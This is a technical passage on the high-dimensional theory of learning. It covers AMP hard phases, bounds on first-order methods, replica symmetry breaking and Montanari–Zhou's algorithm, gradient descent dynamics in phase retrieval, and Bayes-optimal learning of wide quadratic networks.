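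Barbier and colleagues map the hard phase for other kinds of labels. For the perceptron with ±1 weights, AMP needs about 1.493 samples per weight to learn perfectly, while the optimal estimator needs 1.249. Physicists had found the larger number decades earlier but had not interpreted it in terms of algorithms. If most perceptron weights are zero and the rest are Gaussian, there is no hard phase.

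Removing the sign from the labels makes the problem much harder for AMP. If the labels are |x·w*| without noise, recovery is still possible in principle when α > ρ. But AMP does no better than guessing below α = ½, however few weights are non-zero.

When the labels are max(0, x·w*), about half are zero and show only that x·w* is not positive. These zero labels do not lower the number of samples needed in principle, but they do lower the number AMP needs.

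### A limit on every first-order method

AMP might simply be a poor choice of algorithm in the hard phase. Celentano, Montanari and Wu (2020), in *The estimation error of general first order methods*, rule out a large class of alternatives. Their class contains every algorithm of the form

vᵗ⁺¹ = XᵀFₜ(u¹, …, uᵗ; y) + F̃ₜ(v¹, …, vᵗ),

uᵗ = XGₜ(v¹, …, vᵗ) + G̃ₜ(u¹, …, uᵗ⁻¹; y).

The functions act on each entry separately, may change from step to step and can use all earlier results. They must be Lipschitz, meaning their slopes are bounded.

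Gradient descent on the ridge loss fits this form with uᵗ = Xwᵗ and

wᵗ⁺¹ = (1 − ηλ)wᵗ + ηXᵀ(y − uᵗ).

Changing the loss replaces y − uᵗ with another function of y and uᵗ. Momentum uses earlier weights, and a penalty such as the LASSO's adds a proximal step on each weight. The loss need not be convex. Gradient descent on a diagonal linear network also has this form, but its updates violate the Lipschitz condition because they multiply parameters by gradients.

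For linear regression with Gaussian noise, the theorem gives the following bound. Start with τ₁² = (1 + σ²)/α and repeat

qₜ = mmse(τₜ²), τₜ₊₁² = (qₜ + σ²)/α.

In the proportional limit, no method in the class has excess error below qₜ after t iterations, which use t multiplications by Xᵀ and t − 1 by X. The sequence qₜ follows the state evolution of Bayes-optimal AMP, so AMP attains the bound at every step. The full theorem has a similar recursion for labels that depend non-linearly on x·w*.

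The bound also shows how much slower plain gradient descent is than the best first-order method. For a Gaussian teacher with no noise, no penalty and one sample per parameter, the recursion gives the best method an error of qₜ = 1/(t + 1). Krogh and Hertz's law for gradient flow gives an error of about 1/√(2πηt) after t steps of size η. After 100 steps with η = 0.25, the error is about 0.08 for gradient descent and about 0.01 for the best first-order method.

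In the hard phase, the recursion stops at the higher minimum. In the example with α = 0.18, no loss, penalty, step size or momentum in this class can bring the excess error below 0.45 in any fixed number of steps.

In the proof, Celentano and colleagues first rewrite any first-order method as an AMP algorithm followed by functions applied to each entry. State evolution then gives its exact error. To find the best AMP algorithm, they replace the problem with one on an infinite tree, in which weights and samples are nodes and each input entry is an edge. After t steps, an estimate of one weight can depend only on nodes within a certain distance. On a tree, belief propagation gives the best possible estimate from that information. When every node has many neighbours, belief propagation has the same error as Bayes-optimal AMP on the original problem.

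### What the limit leaves open

The theorem fixes the number of steps while d grows, or lets it grow only after d has gone to infinity. Gradient descent is often run for longer. The theorem does not cover methods that take log d or d² steps, so a small effect that builds up over many steps could in principle get them past the barrier.

The limit also depends on the inputs having independent Gaussian entries. Where the inputs can be chosen, as in some imaging and communication systems, a design called spatial coupling can remove the hard phase. *Statistical physics-based reconstruction in compressed sensing* (2011) divides the weights and samples into blocks and makes each block of samples depend mainly on neighbouring blocks of weights. The first block gets enough extra samples for AMP to recover its weights. Knowing these weights makes the next block easier to recover, and recovery continues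 this way through the system.

When a tenth of the weights are non-zero and there is no noise, the first block needs more than about 0.208 samples per weight, but the average over many blocks can approach 0.1. Barbier and colleagues prove that AMP always reaches the Bayes-optimal error in the limit of a large coupled system. In that limit, the labels of the coupled system carry the same information about the weights as those of the original one, so the hard phase is not caused by a lack of information. The gain depends on using the prior. Minimising the sum of the absolute values of the weights instead performs slightly worse with these inputs than with ordinary random ones.

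Some noiseless problems can also be solved by a very different kind of algorithm. Suppose every teacher weight is −1, 0 or 1. If the inputs and the label are known to enough digits, a single label, the sum of the xⱼw*ⱼ, almost always determines all the weights. In the 1980s, Jeffrey Lagarias and Andrew Odlyzko showed that lattice reduction, which searches for short vectors in a grid of points, solves almost all problems of this type in polynomial time. It needs on the order of d² digits and fails unless any noise is extremely small. It therefore doesn't overcome the barrier in ordinary noisy regression, but it shows that a barrier for AMP needn't apply to every efficient algorithm.

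Maleki and colleagues say it is still an open question whether AMP is the best efficient algorithm for noisy problems. They describe separate evidence from the shape of the training loss. In sparse regression, low-loss weight vectors can form disconnected clusters. A random start usually leads to a cluster that doesn't contain the teacher, and a local method would have to pass through high-loss weights to leave it. This evidence applies only to the loss in question. In the planted clique problem, which involves finding a hidden group of fully connected nodes in a random network, the natural loss has such clusters even where a modified loss is easy to minimise.

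### Sampling with Langevin dynamics

Langevin dynamics, the noisy form of gradient flow described earlier, can also sample from this posterior:

dw = ∇log P(w | X, y) dt + √2 dB,

where B is Brownian motion. A single late sample has an excess error of 2q, so the student has to average many samples to reach q.

Fan and colleagues analyse this process when the student's prior may be wrong. At long times, the error q of the posterior mean and the posterior variance V per weight satisfy two linked equations. The true measurement noise for one weight is (q + σ²)/α, but the student's posterior uses (V + σ²)/α. With the correct prior, q = V and the equations reduce to the fixed-point equation of Φ.

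The log-Sobolev inequality mentioned earlier is enough for Langevin dynamics to reach this fixed point, and the time this takes doesn't depend on d if the inequality's constant doesn't. The theorem also requires a smooth prior density that is positive everywhere, which excludes priors that make some weights exactly zero.

One could replace the zeros with a narrow Gaussian, but the known conditions for the inequality are then of little use. Suppose nine tenths of the weights have variance 0.01 and the rest have variance 10. This prior is not log-concave, so the condition for log-concave priors doesn't apply. The condition for noisy labels requires a noise variance above e^400,000, and the condition for large datasets is just as extreme. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so Langevin dynamics may work even when they are far from being met.

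This can't work inside a hard phase, however. Langevin dynamics with small discrete steps is a first-order method with added randomness. If it converged to the posterior in a fixed time, averaging its samples would give an error below the limit for first-order methods. So no log-Sobolev inequality can hold uniformly in d inside a hard phase.

### When the prior is unknown

Without noise, the student needs little knowledge of the prior. *Probabilistic Reconstruction in Compressed Sensing* argues this by counting constraints. Near the teacher, the prior fixes (1 − ρ)d weights at zero and the labels impose αd equations. If α > ρ, there are more constraints than weights, and the posterior concentrates on the teacher. This holds even if the student assumes the wrong fraction of non-zero weights or the wrong distribution for their values, as long as that distribution allows the true values. With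 noise, a wrong prior generally raises the error.

In the same paper, AMP learns the prior as it runs. After each update, it re-estimates the fraction of non-zero weights, their mean and variance, and the noise level by looking for the values that make the data most probable.

Fan and colleagues take a similar approach with Langevin dynamics, updating the parameters of the prior along with the weights. If a uniform log-Sobolev inequality holds, these parameters approach stationary points of the replica-symmetric free energy in a time that does not depend on d. If the prior is a log-concave density of known shape but unknown position, the only stationary point is the true position.

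With other priors, the free energy can have several stationary points. Fan and colleagues simulated a mixture of two Gaussians with different widths and unknown centres, with up to 5,000 samples or parameters. For every α they tried between 0.25 and 4, the free energy had one minimum at the true centres and another at a wrong pair. For small α, the wrong pair was close to the true centres swapped. The starting values determine which stationary point the process approaches, so a student may have to try several starts to learn the right prior.

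## Non-convex losses

In sparse regression, the square loss was convex and the difficulty came from the prior. If the student's output is a non-linear function of x·w, the training loss can have many minima, and gradient descent may stop at a poor one. The replica method still predicts the lowest loss, but it requires a more complicated assumption about overlaps, and efficient algorithms may be unable to find weights that achieve that loss.

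The simplest example is the single-index model, in which the label y = φ(x·w*) plus noise depends on the input through one projection. The student predicts σ(x·w), where σ may differ from φ. If the inputs are Gaussian and the student's weights have the same norm as the teacher's weights w*, with |w|²/d = 1, the test error depends only on the overlap r = w·w*/d. A small two-layer network uses a few projections instead of one.

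### Copies with several overlaps

Replica symmetry breaking occurs when the loss has many valleys of nearly equal depth. At low temperature, two copies then have a large overlap q₁ if they lie in the same valley and a smaller overlap q₀ if they don't.

The simplest version of the calculation divides the k copies into groups of size s, with overlap q₁ within a group and q₀ between groups. Each copy shares its group with s − 1 of the other k − 1 copies. As k goes to 0, the fraction (s − 1)/(k − 1) tends to 1 − s, so s becomes the probability that two copies lie in different valleys.

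Around 1980, Giorgio Parisi found that the replica calculation for some disordered magnets requires infinitely many levels of nested groups. The valleys of these magnets contain smaller valleys, and the overlaps take a continuous range of values. A non-decreasing function v(t), the probability that two copies have an overlap of at most t, then replaces the numbers q₀, q₁ and s.

### What Parisi's formula computes

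As the temperature falls, the copies gather in the deepest valley, and the probability of finding two of them in different valleys shrinks like 1/β. The zero-temperature formula therefore uses μ(t), the limit of βv(t). Montanari and Zhou (2026), in *Replica Symmetry Breaking and Algorithmic Thresholds in Empirical Risk Minimization*, derived it with replicas for single-index and multi-index models. Let ℓ(y, u) be the loss on a sample when x·w = u. For one projection, the formula is

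−(lowest average loss) = max over r of the min over μ and c of F,

F = E[f(r², r v*)] + (1/2α) ∫ dt/(c + ∫ₜ¹ μ(s) ds),

where v* = x·w* and the outer integral runs from r² to 1. The function f(t, u) also depends on the label y. One finds it by starting at t = 1 with minus the Moreau envelope of the loss, −M_c[ℓ](u), and solving backwards in t:

∂f/∂t + ½ ∂²f/∂u² + ½ μ(t)(∂f/∂u)² = 0.

The number c is the response, which the ridge equations called g. If μ is zero everywhere, the last term disappears and the equation describes the diffusion of heat. Its solution averages the envelope over Gaussian noise, which gives the replica-symmetric formula

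F = −E M_c[ℓ](r v* + √(1 − r²) z) + (1 − r²)/(2αc).

A non-zero μ corrects this value to account for many valleys. The formula predicts the lowest training loss, and the best r gives the test error of the weights that attain it. Mathematicians have proved formulas of this kind for spin glasses, but Montanari and Zhou state theirs as a conjecture.

### Why the global minimum may be out of reach

We can solve one example almost by hand. Let the labels be pure noise of variance 1, and let the student have σ(u) = (u³ − 3u)/√6. It tries to maximise the correlation

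(1/√(nd)) Σ y σ(x·w).

Any correlation it finds is overfitting, because there is no teacher. With very many samples per parameter, Montanari and Zhou's formulas simplify, and the highest correlation is the minimum over μ and c of

½ ∫ μ(t) ξ′(t) dt + ½ c ξ′(1) + ½ ∫ dt/(c + ∫ₜ¹ μ(s) ds).

Here ξ(t) = t³ is the covariance between the outputs of two students with overlap t, and the outer integrals run from 0 to 1.

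Setting μ = 0 gives √3 ≈ 1.732, the replica-symmetric answer. The best non-decreasing μ is a constant, and it lowers the answer to 1.657, the predicted global maximum. Without the requirement that μ be non-decreasing, the minimum falls to 1.633, with μ proportional to t^(−3/2).

A decreasing μ can't describe the overlaps of any set of copies, but 1.633 is the correlation that the best known efficient algorithms reach. Under some conditions, Montanari and Zhou prove the same kind of result for their algorithm in single-index models. The best loss the algorithm can reach comes from minimising Parisi's functional F over a larger set of functions μ, which includes decreasing ones. The algorithm reaches the global optimum when the minimiser over this larger set is non-decreasing.

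In the example, the best weight vectors lie in valleys that are orthogonal to each other, and no two of them have an intermediate overlap. An algorithm whose output changes only slightly when the data change slightly can't cross this gap. Researchers have used this idea to prove that, for related spin glasses, no such algorithm does better than the value from the larger set. The loss in correlation is only 1.5% here.

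### The threshold for a single informative optimum

With more data, the landscape usually becomes simpler. Montanari and Zhou describe a threshold α_tr, which depends on the teacher, the student and the noise. Above it, the training loss has a single global minimum, which overlaps with the teacher and has positive curvature in every direction. Suitable efficient algorithms can find it. Below α_tr, weights with near-minimal loss may be almost orthogonal to the teacher, or there may be an informative minimum that efficient algorithms can't find or around which the loss is flat in some direction. The threshold can also be zero or infinite.

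This general picture draws on several earlier results. Montanari and Zhou prove part of it for single-index models with large enough α. They assume that with infinite data the loss would be lowest at the teacher and would rise at a non-zero rate as r moves away from 1. Parisi's formula then has a replica-symmetric solution, and 1 − r² is at most a constant divided by α. Combined with other recent theorems, and under their additional conditions, this proves the predicted errors:

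test loss = E ℓ(y, r v* + √(1 − r²) z),

training loss = min over U of E ℓ(y, r v* + √(1 − r²)(z + U)), with E[U²] ≤ 1/α.

The two expressions differ only by U. Training lowers the loss by shifting the student's outputs on the training samples, with a mean squared shift of at most (1 − r²)/α.

### The two-stage algorithm

Below the threshold, Montanari and Zhou use AMP in two stages. The first stage repeats an ordinary AMP step until the weights converge, with overlap r and mean square q ≤ 1. These weights equal r times the teacher's plus noise of variance q − r². The signal-to-noise ratio r²/(q − r²) can take any value up to that of Bayes-optimal AMP.

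The second stage lengthens the weight vector in many small steps until its entries have mean square 1. Each step is nearly orthogonal to the earlier ones, and every step after the first is also nearly orthogonal to the teacher. The second stage therefore adds no information about the teacher and only lowers the training loss.

The main theorem gives the distribution of the final output u on a training sample:

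u = s + F₁(s, y)/α + ∫ (1 + φₜ) dBₜ.

Here s = r v* + √(q − r²) z, B is Brownian motion, and t runs from q to 1. On a new sample, the output would be s + ∫ dBₜ. The function F₁ describes the shift from the first stage, and φₜ describes the shifts from the second, with E[φₜ²] ≤ 1/α. The first-stage shift has mean square (q − r²)/α and the second-stage shifts add at most (1 − q)/α, so the total is at most (1 − r²)/α, the same limit as before. However, φₜ can depend only on the path up to t, because each step of the algorithm cannot use information from later steps.

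The average of ℓ(y, u) is the training loss, and the test loss again depends only on r. The theorem holds for Gaussian inputs and any fixed number of student and teacher projections. A fixed number of iterations comes within any chosen distance of the best loss this class of algorithms can reach. Montanari and Zhou expect that no polynomial-time algorithm can reach a lower loss, but haven't proved it. The theorem doesn't cover gradient descent.

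### Gradient descent compared with the prediction

To test gradient descent, Montanari and Zhou simulated a teacher with y = √λ max(0, x·w*) plus noise of variance 1. The student maximised the correlation Σ y σ(x·w), where σ(u) = u + √2(u² − 1) differs from the teacher's function. They used projected gradient descent, which rescales w to its fixed length after every step. They simulated 100 parameters and 20,000 samples, with λ between 0 and 0.05, and averaged the results over 100 runs. The theory describes the limit of large α and small λ with αλ fixed.

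The overlap, training error and test error of projected gradient descent closely matched the predictions for the two-stage algorithm. Gradient descent and the two-stage algorithm both had a substantially higher test error than Bayes-optimal AMP, which is given the true form of the teacher. Most of this gap comes from the objective, and a better optimiser would probably not help, because gradient descent does about as well as the best known algorithm for this objective.

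This example doesn't test replica symmetry breaking, though. In the same limit, the formulas call for a second stage only if

(1 − r²) ξ″(1) > ξ′(1).

The student's covariance function is ξ(t) = t + 4t², so the condition is 8(1 − r²) > 9, which is never true. Montanari and Zhou also tried students with a cubic term, σ(u) = u + b(u³ − 3u)/√6, for b = 1, 2 and 5. The condition holds for these when r is below about 0.58, 0.68 and 0.70 respectively. Projected gradient descent still followed the predictions closely. The errors grew with b, and the gap to Bayes-optimal AMP was widest when αλ was small.

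### Phase retrieval

In phase retrieval, the labels lose the sign of x·w*. Optical detectors, for example, record the intensity of light but not its phase. In the real-valued version without noise, the label is (x·w*)². When α exceeds ½, a spectral method can find weights that overlap with the teacher by using an eigenvector of a weighted version of XᵀX. For a Gaussian teacher, Barbier and colleagues found that AMP achieves exact recovery from about α = 1.13, close to the theoretical minimum of 1. Gradient descent needs considerably more data than AMP.

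The teacher w* and its opposite −w* produce the same labels, so gradient descent from a random start has to amplify an initial overlap with w* of about 1/√d. In DMFT, this overlap starts at exactly zero and stays there. Han notes that the theory effectively treats a random start as a start from zero weights, so it misses how gradient descent escapes. If the overlap grows as e^(γt)/√d, it reaches order 1 only after a time of about log(d)/(2γ), which doubles when d goes from a thousand to a million.

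Montanari and Wang (2026), in *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, use DMFT to find out whether this growth happens at all. Long before log d, the student has already fitted the training data to some extent, with no overlap with the teacher. The gradient is then small, and the next movement depends on the curvature of the loss. With G the second derivative of ℓ on a sample, the matrix of curvatures is

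H = (1/α) Σ G x xᵀ.

If H has a negative eigenvalue whose eigenvector overlaps with w*, the student can move downhill towards the teacher. Let a(z) be the average of 1/(eigenvalue − z), for z below the bulk of the eigenvalues. Such an isolated eigenvalue lies at a negative z that satisfies

z + 1/a = E[αG/(α + Ga)],

z = E[αG v*²/(α + Ga)].

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

1/a = E[αG(1 − v*²)/(α + Ga)].

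If G were independent of v*² = (x·w*)², the right side would be zero and there would be no solution. Samples with large |v*| must have low or negative curvature, because moving towards the teacher changes their outputs most. DMFT gives the joint distribution of G and v* on the training samples at any fixed time. This distribution is hard to compute because the weights at which the curvature is measured depend on the same data.

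For a single neuron with a smooth version of the ReLU and the Huber loss, the predicted threshold is α ≈ 6.0. In simulations with 1,000 to 4,000 parameters, gradient descent from a random start began to succeed close to this value. Starting from the best spectral estimate reduced the data needed about fivefold. The threshold also depends on the loss, the step size and the form of the student. *Complex Dynamics in Simple Neural Networks* (2020) had earlier obtained 13.8 for its own version of the problem, using a replica calculation to approximate the distribution of student and teacher outputs.

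Above the threshold, the student generalises late. In one run with 5,000 parameters and α = 17.5, the training loss fell first while the test loss stayed near its initial value. Later the weights aligned with the teacher and the test loss dropped to the level of the training loss. The delay grows as α approaches the threshold from above. Montanari and Wang suggest that this explains grokking.

They prove the transition in the curvature, first at any fixed time and then in the long-time limit, provided that the DMFT solution converges. Celentano and colleagues point out that other long-time behaviour is possible in non-convex problems. Simulations support the hypothesis that negative curvature leads to successful learning after a time of order log d, but this has not been proved. Han proves that gradient descent from a random start succeeds in phase retrieval, including for non-Gaussian inputs,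 but only when n is much larger than d². Earlier proofs for Gaussian inputs require n to be of order d times a power of log d.

### Why bad minima need not trap gradient descent

Gradient descent often succeeds while the loss still has bad minima. *Who is Afraid of Big Bad Minima?* (2019) found the reason in a related problem, recovering a hidden vector from a noisy matrix and a noisy tensor. Gradient flow first approaches a particular group of minima with high loss. As the signal gets stronger, these minima turn into saddles with a downhill direction towards the hidden vector, while other bad minima still exist.

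Maillard, Bonnaire and Biroli (2026), in *Topological Exploration of High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Landscapes*, mapped the same process in phase retrieval. They used the loss

(u² − v*²)²/(0.01 + v*²),

whose denominator limits the influence of samples with large labels. The Kac–Rice formula gives the average number of minima at each loss and overlap, which grows exponentially with d. At zero overlap with the teacher, the minima with the highest loss become unstable towards the teacher at α ≈ 2.76. The instability spreads to lower losses as α increases and reaches the lowest minima at about 4.39. The formula itself doesn't detect a single downhill direction, so it continues to count these points as minima until α ≈ 7.49. At α = 6.5, for example, it predicts about e^(0.007d) of them, although all have become saddles.

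Gradient descent with 512 parameters behaved consistently with this picture. When it got stuck, the loss was close to that of the most numerous minima, and the curvatures of the loss followed the predicted distribution. From starting points uncorrelated with the teacher, it began to succeed near the α at which these typical minima become unstable. To reduce finite-size effects, Maillard and colleagues held the overlap with the teacher fixed at first, then let the weights move freely. At the minima where gradient descent got stuck, the student's outputs matched the training labels well even at zero overlap, so a good fit was little evidence that the student had learned the teacher's weights.

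The derivation has the level of rigour usual in physics and averages the number of minima over datasets. A few unusual datasets can dominate this average, so a large value doesn't prove that a typical dataset has any minima.

*High-Dimensional Non-Convex Landscapes and Gradient Descent Dynamics* (2023) describes the reverse case for the matrix-tensor problem. In a range of parameters, informative minima exist, but gradient flow typically can't find them and settles at a loss well above the lowest one. Predicting the outcome therefore requires knowing which minima gradient descent approaches, as well as which minima exist.

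### A wide network with quadratic activations

A network whose number of hidden units m grows with d has of order d² weights, so it needs of order d² samples. Maillard, Troiani and colleagues (2024), in *Bayes-optimal learning of an extensive-width neural network from quadratically many samples*, solved such a case. The teacher averages the squared outputs of its hidden units:

y = (1/m) Σ (x·w_k)² = xᵀSx, with S = (1/m) Σ w_k w_kᵀ.

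With m = 1, this is phase retrieval. In general, the labels depend on the weights only through the matrix S and are linear in S. The problem therefore resembles linear regression with S as the unknown, although the training loss is not convex in the weights.

Let κ = m/d, and let α now stand for n/d². Without label noise, the Bayes-optimal error, scaled to equal 1 when there are no data, is 2ακ/p, where p solves

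1 − 2α = (4π²/(3p)) ∫ ρ(μ)³ dμ.

Here ρ is the eigenvalue density of S after adding a symmetric Gaussian noise matrix of variance 1/p. As in the one-weight problems of linear regression, the samples act like a single noisy measurement of the unknown, and more data mean a larger p. The error reaches zero at

α = κ − κ²/2 for κ ≤ 1, and α = ½ for κ ≥ 1.

This threshold also equals the number of free parameters in S divided by d². It is 0.375 when there are half as many hidden units as inputs. An algorithm that combines AMP with matrix denoising reaches the Bayes-optimal error at every α and κ, so this problem has no hard phase.

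Without noise, gradient descent starting from weights drawn from the teacher's distribution reached zero training loss with about twice the Bayes-optimal error. Averaging the predictions of many runs brought the error very close to the optimum. As in noiseless least squares with fewer samples than parameters, each run seems to end at a random draw from the posterior, but here the evidence comes only from simulations. Earlier work had proved that the loss has no bad local minima when m ≥ d, which helps explain why training reaches zero loss, but not why the end points look like posterior draws.

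Label noise removes the basis for this agreement. The posterior accounts for errors in the labels but the student's loss does not, so training to convergence fits part of the noise. In least squares, the error then stays above the Bayes-optimal level even after averaging over random initialisations, though early stopping or a penalty can reduce it. The same is likely to hold here.

Quadratic activations also avoid one difficulty, since the student can learn S without identifying the teacher's individual hidden units. *Statistical physics of deep learning* (Barbier, Camilli and colleagues, 2025) derives the Bayes-optimal error for more general activations and for several layers. With enough data, the optimal student specialises, meaning its hidden units begin to match the teacher's. Below this transition, it does no better than a well-tuned kernel method. In the paper's experiments with one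 and two hidden layers, training algorithms could get stuck at worse solutions that the theory also predicts. Whether they reached the optimum depended on the target, particularly on whether the teacher's output weights were discrete.
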